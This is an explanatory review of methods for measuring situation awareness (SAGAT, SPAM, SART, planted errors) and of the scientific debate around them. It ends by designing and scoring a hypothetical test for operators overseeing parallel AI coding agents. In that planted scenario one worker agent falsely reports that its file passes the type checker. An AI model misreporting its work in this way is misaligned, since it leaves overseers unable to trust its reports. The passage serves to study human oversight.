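Endsley's chapter in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) sets out rules for measuring awareness by asking operators questions. Researchers should choose the questions at random from a list of everything the operator needs to know, because people who can guess the questions will pay more attention to what they cover. An answer counts as right if it is close enough for the job, such as within 10 miles per hour of an aircraft's true speed, and a skipped question counts as wrong.

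The stops could change how people work. Endsley tested this by having six former fighter pilots fly a total of 90 simulated missions, some with a stop, some in which a stop was possible but did not happen, and some with no possibility of one. The numbers of kills and losses did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and Endsley concluded that the method does not interfere with performance. Six pilots are too few to support that conclusion firmly, and the analysis treated the missions as independent even though each pilot flew 15.

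People who work with screens don't need to memorize everything on them. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) give the example of an air traffic controller who doesn't remember an aircraft's call sign but knows where to find it. In their Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay on while a researcher asks a question, and the main score is how long the person takes to answer. A quick answer suggests that the person either knew the information or knew where to look.

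The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on people's own judgment. Its developer, R. M. Taylor, derived ten rating scales from aircrew's descriptions of flying. Some scales concern the demands on a person's attention, others the supply of attention they have available, and the rest their understanding of the situation. The average ratings combine into one score:

*awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)*

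Suppose two operators both rate their understanding of a run at 6 out of 7 and their supply of attention at 5. One has little to do and rates demand at 2, so the SART score is 6 − (2 − 5) = 9. The other is busy and rates demand at 6, so the score is 6 − (6 − 5) = 5. Their scores differ by four points even though they report the same understanding. Endsley criticized SART for mixing workload with awareness in this way. Taylor replied that aircrew, who introduced the term, associate awareness with managing attention. He added that researchers who start from a narrow definition will accept only the evidence that fits it.

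Researchers can also plant an error in the task and record whether the person notices it, and how quickly. This is closer to real work than a quiz, but someone has to design each error, and a session can include only a few.

### Twelve controllers, four methods

Durso and colleagues tried all four methods on the same 12 air traffic control instructors, who each handled five half-hour sessions of simulated traffic. In the SPAM session, the questions came by telephone. The instructors took almost 10 seconds to pick up and another 4 to answer.

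An expert judged the instructors' performance in two ways. During most sessions, the expert noted which aspects of their work were less than satisfactory. At the end of each session, the expert counted the instructions the remaining aircraft still needed. A lower count suggested more efficient control.

The SAGAT answers and an effort rating together explained 74% of the variation in the number of remaining actions. Instructors who answered more questions about the future had fewer actions remaining, while those who answered more about the present had more. The four who did well only on questions about the present averaged 24 remaining actions, compared with 8 for the two who did well only on questions about the future. Durso and colleagues suggest that attention to the present may reduce attention to the future.

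The 74% may not hold up in another group, because the study had only 12 people and many possible predictors. Still, the result is a good reason to score questions about the present and the future separately. An operator of AI agents might know exactly how many workers are active because they keep watching the count, but watching the count might also make them miss which worker is about to need help.

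The instructors noticed 50% of the planted errors when working alone and 54% when working with an assistant. Those who did well in one session did not tend to do well in the other. A few planted errors can therefore help researchers compare two displays across a group, but they are a poor way to rank individuals. None of the other three methods predicted how many errors an instructor would notice when working alone, so a test with both questions and planted errors should reveal more than either alone.

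### Do people know how much they know?

The instructors rated their own awareness at 45 out of 51 on average, although they had caught only about half of the planted errors in earlier sessions. The traffic differed between sessions, so this comparison is only suggestive. The instructors who claimed to understand the situation best also left more actions undone.

In a much larger study, which Bell and Waag describe in Garland and Endsley's collection, 238 F-15 fighter pilots rated their own awareness, and their supervisors and peers rated it too. Supervisors and peers agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.9, but the pilots' ratings of themselves correlated with the others' at only 0.45 to 0.57. These ratings concerned each pilot's general ability, and colleagues can share a mistaken impression. But when 40 of the pilots flew simulated combat, the squadrons' ratings correlated at 0.56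 with the scores of two expert observers who did not know the pilots.

Self-ratings do less well when compared with tested knowledge. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which brings together 14 earlier reviews, reports that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. Self-ratings seem to reflect how confident and busy people feel. They can also depend on the outcome, because people who do well tend to conclude that they knew what was going on.

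In the ParallelPilot experiment, Long and colleagues asked developers to rate their own awareness. The developers completed more tickets with the tool, so their higher ratings may partly reflect how well the work had gone.

The same review of reviews reports more support for SAGAT. SAGAT detected a difference in about 86% of 152 studies in which researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, compared with 64% for SPAM in its own set of studies. SPAM's questions also worsened performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT. Both comparisons come from an analysis by Endsley, who invented SAGAT. In some studies, a measure may also have found no difference because awareness did not differ between the conditions.

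### Is awareness more than a label?

Some researchers doubt that there is a single thing to measure. In 2004, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called situation awareness a "folk model", an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They objected that such explanations are circular and that no observation could prove them wrong. They wanted researchers to break such ideas down into specific things they can observe. For someone supervising agents, these might include which screens the operator opened and what was on them.

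Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that the concept already had a solid experimental basis, because researchers can test what people know separately from how well they perform. Operators can make bad decisions even when they are well informed, or succeed by luck when they are not.

Charles Billings took a position between these two in Garland and Endsley's collection. He argued that awareness is an abstraction that nobody can measure or use to explain an error, but that researchers can measure what a person knows about particular aspects of a situation. On this view, "the operator believed 24 files had passed, when 23 had" is a useful finding, but "the operator had poor awareness" is not.

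The critics would presumably want evidence from a prediction that could turn out wrong. Researchers would have to choose the questions and score the answers before they knew how the work turned out. If the scores then predicted performance better than workload or experience did, the critics would find it hard to call awareness just another name for the outcome. The defenders already accept tests of this kind, so they should accept repeated failures to predict performance as evidence against a measure.

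Endsley's 2021 review, the main attempt to combine such evidence, reported average correlations between awareness and performance of 0.41 to 0.53, depending on the measure. These averages have a serious flaw because they include only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, as *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) showed in a critique of the version first published online. Endsley's reason was that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, but the rule removed 124 of the 241 correlations that Bakdash and colleagues examined. In a typical study of 24 people, a correlation had to be at least about 0.27 to be included.

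When Bakdash and colleagues included every reported correlation, the average correlation between awareness and performance fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring these figures shows that awareness accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance, down from 21%. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association. Awareness scores predict performance to some extent, which counts against the claim that the concept is empty. But most of the variation has other causes, so a high score can't replace checking the work itself.

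### A test for the 40-file migration

A test of operators can use specific questions, as Billings suggested, without settling the dispute. AI runs vary, so the researchers would record one migration and replay it to every participant. Participants could open any screen and report problems, but could not redirect the worker agents. Endsley notes that people who only watch may differ in awareness from people who do the task, so a second version with live agents would be worthwhile.

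Suppose that at the time of the test, 24 workers have reported success, ten are active and six have not started. The researchers have planted two events. First, the worker on file 17 reported that its file passed the type checker, but the file contains an error. Second, the session switched to auto mode, in which Claude Code's classifier reviews the commands workers want to run. Before the switch, workers could edit files but needed the operator's approval to run commands. The label in the status bar changed, but no message appeared.

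| Level | Question | Source of the right answer | Accepted answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Perception | How many workers are active? | Log of when workers started and ended | 9 to 11 |
| Perception | How many finished files pass the type checker? | A fresh run of the type checker | 23 |
| Comprehension | Which two files are receiving conflicting edits? | Changes to the files | 12 and 31 |
| Comprehension | Which file's worker keeps repeating a failed command? | Record of tool calls | 8 |
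| Projection | Which file's worker will need an answer next? | The rest of the recording | 22 |
| Projection | Who will review the next command? | Log of permission modes | The classifier |

All the correct answers come from records that the agents did not write. If the researchers relied on the workers' reports, they would mark "24 files pass" as correct and give the operator credit for believing file 17's worker.

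The tolerance for each count depends on what the operator would use it for. An operator can estimate the remaining time equally well from a count of nine active workers or ten. But the planted failure is the difference between 23 and 24 passing files, so even with a tolerance of one, an operator who missed it could be marked correct. For the questions about the future, an expert with access to all the records should confirm that the answer was foreseeable.

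The screens stay visible, as in SPAM, because operators can normally look things up. But an operator who had ignored the status bar for ten minutes could read it when asked and get full credit. The researchers should therefore also stop the replay at other random moments, hide the screens and ask similar questions, as in SAGAT. Operators who do well only with the screens visible can find the information but were not keeping it in mind.

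The questions could also reveal the planted events to participants. Participants should have a few minutes to report each event unprompted before any question mentions it, and the six questions should be part of a longer list.

The screens may not show the answers to some questions. In the same collection, Billings describes Richard Pew's distinction between the awareness a perfect observer could get from the available information and the awareness a person actually has. If no screen shows which workers are making conflicting edits, a wrong answer is evidence that the display is inadequate. If a screen showed the conflict and the operator missed it, the cause may be training, workload or a confusing layout.

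The researchers should repeat the test with different numbers of workers. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that the awareness of people operating unmanned vehicles fell by about 20% as their workload rose.

### Scoring one operator

After each answer, the operator states how likely it is to be right. The last column of this invented example gives the squared difference between that confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

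| Question | Operator's answer | Right? | Time | Confidence | Squared difference |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Active workers | 9 | Yes | 6 s | 80% | 0.04 |
| Files that pass | 24 | No | 5 s | 90% | 0.81 |
| Conflicting edits | 12 and 31 | Yes | 20 s | 70% | 0.09 |
| Repeated failure | 8 | Yes | 16 s | 60% | 0.16 |
| Next to need an answer | 8 | No | 15 s | 50% | 0.25 |
| Reviewer of commands | The operator | No | 4 s | 100% | 1.00 |

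The operator got three of the six questions right, including both about comprehension, but got both predictions wrong. The right answers took 14 seconds on average. Wrong answers are better left out of the average, because the quickest answer was also the most dangerous. The operator believed they would still have to approve each command, which is mode confusion. They reported neither planted event, so their detection score is zero out of two.

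Confidence is useful if it matches accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. This operator's confidence averaged 75% and their accuracy was 50%, so they were overconfident by 25 percentage points. Their confidence was also higher for wrong answers (80%) than for right ones (70%).

The Brier score combines these problems in one number:

*Brier score = average of (confidence − result)² = 2.35 ÷ 6 = 0.39*

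A lower score is better, and someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25. This operator did worse than that, mainly because they were certain about the permission mode and were wrong. Six answers are too few to judge one person's calibration, but researchers could combine the answers of everyone who used the same display.

The test produces seven results per person: accuracy at three levels, response time, calibration and the detection of two events. If a new display made no difference and the seven results were independent, the chance of at least one appearing significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. The researchers should decide in advance which result is most important. Otherwise they could repeat the mistake that Bakdash and colleagues criticized, counting a study as a success because of one significant correlation.

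### What 12 or 16 people can show

Existing studies of displays for AI agents have mostly measured other things.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Long and colleagues | 16 | Completed tickets, time, and ratings of awareness and control |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | Correct judgments of finished answers, time and confidence |
| Sheng and colleagues | 12 | Number of failures reported in a finished run, and confidence |
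| Pu and colleagues | 16 | Time away from the task, and ratings of involvement and workload |

The number of completed tickets shows how much work got done, and a person's judgment of a finished answer shows whether they caught an error, but neither shows what the person knew while the agents were working.

The studies are also small, which matters most when they find no difference. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. When each person tries both displays, the size of the effect is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The smallest effect that a study can detect with 80% power is roughly:

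*smallest effect = (1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √(number of participants)*

The first number is the usual threshold for significance, and the second is the margin needed to pass it four times out of five. The formula gives 0.81 for 12 people and 0.70 for 16. These figures are slightly too low, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. The table's figures assume a paired t-test, which corrects for this.

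| Participants | Smallest effect with 80% power | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 | Smallest observed effect that is significant |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 12 | 0.89 | 35% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 46% | 0.53 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 81% | 0.35 |

A study with 12 or 16 people would miss a medium effect size of 0.5 more often than not. In the ParallelPilot experiment, the average rating for sense of control rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, which was not significant. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the experiment could reliably detect only an average rise of about 1.1 points or more. It would have had about a one in four chance of detecting a true improvement of half a point.

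Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in accuracy with their new interface, but the confidence interval for the effect size ran from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate harm and a large benefit. They calculated effect sizes differently, so the table does not apply exactly.

Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they find. With 16 people, a difference is significant only if the observed effect is at least 0.53. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by more than three-quarters. Recruiting 34 people would reduce the problem. Asking each person more questions would also help, because one lucky guess would affect their score less.
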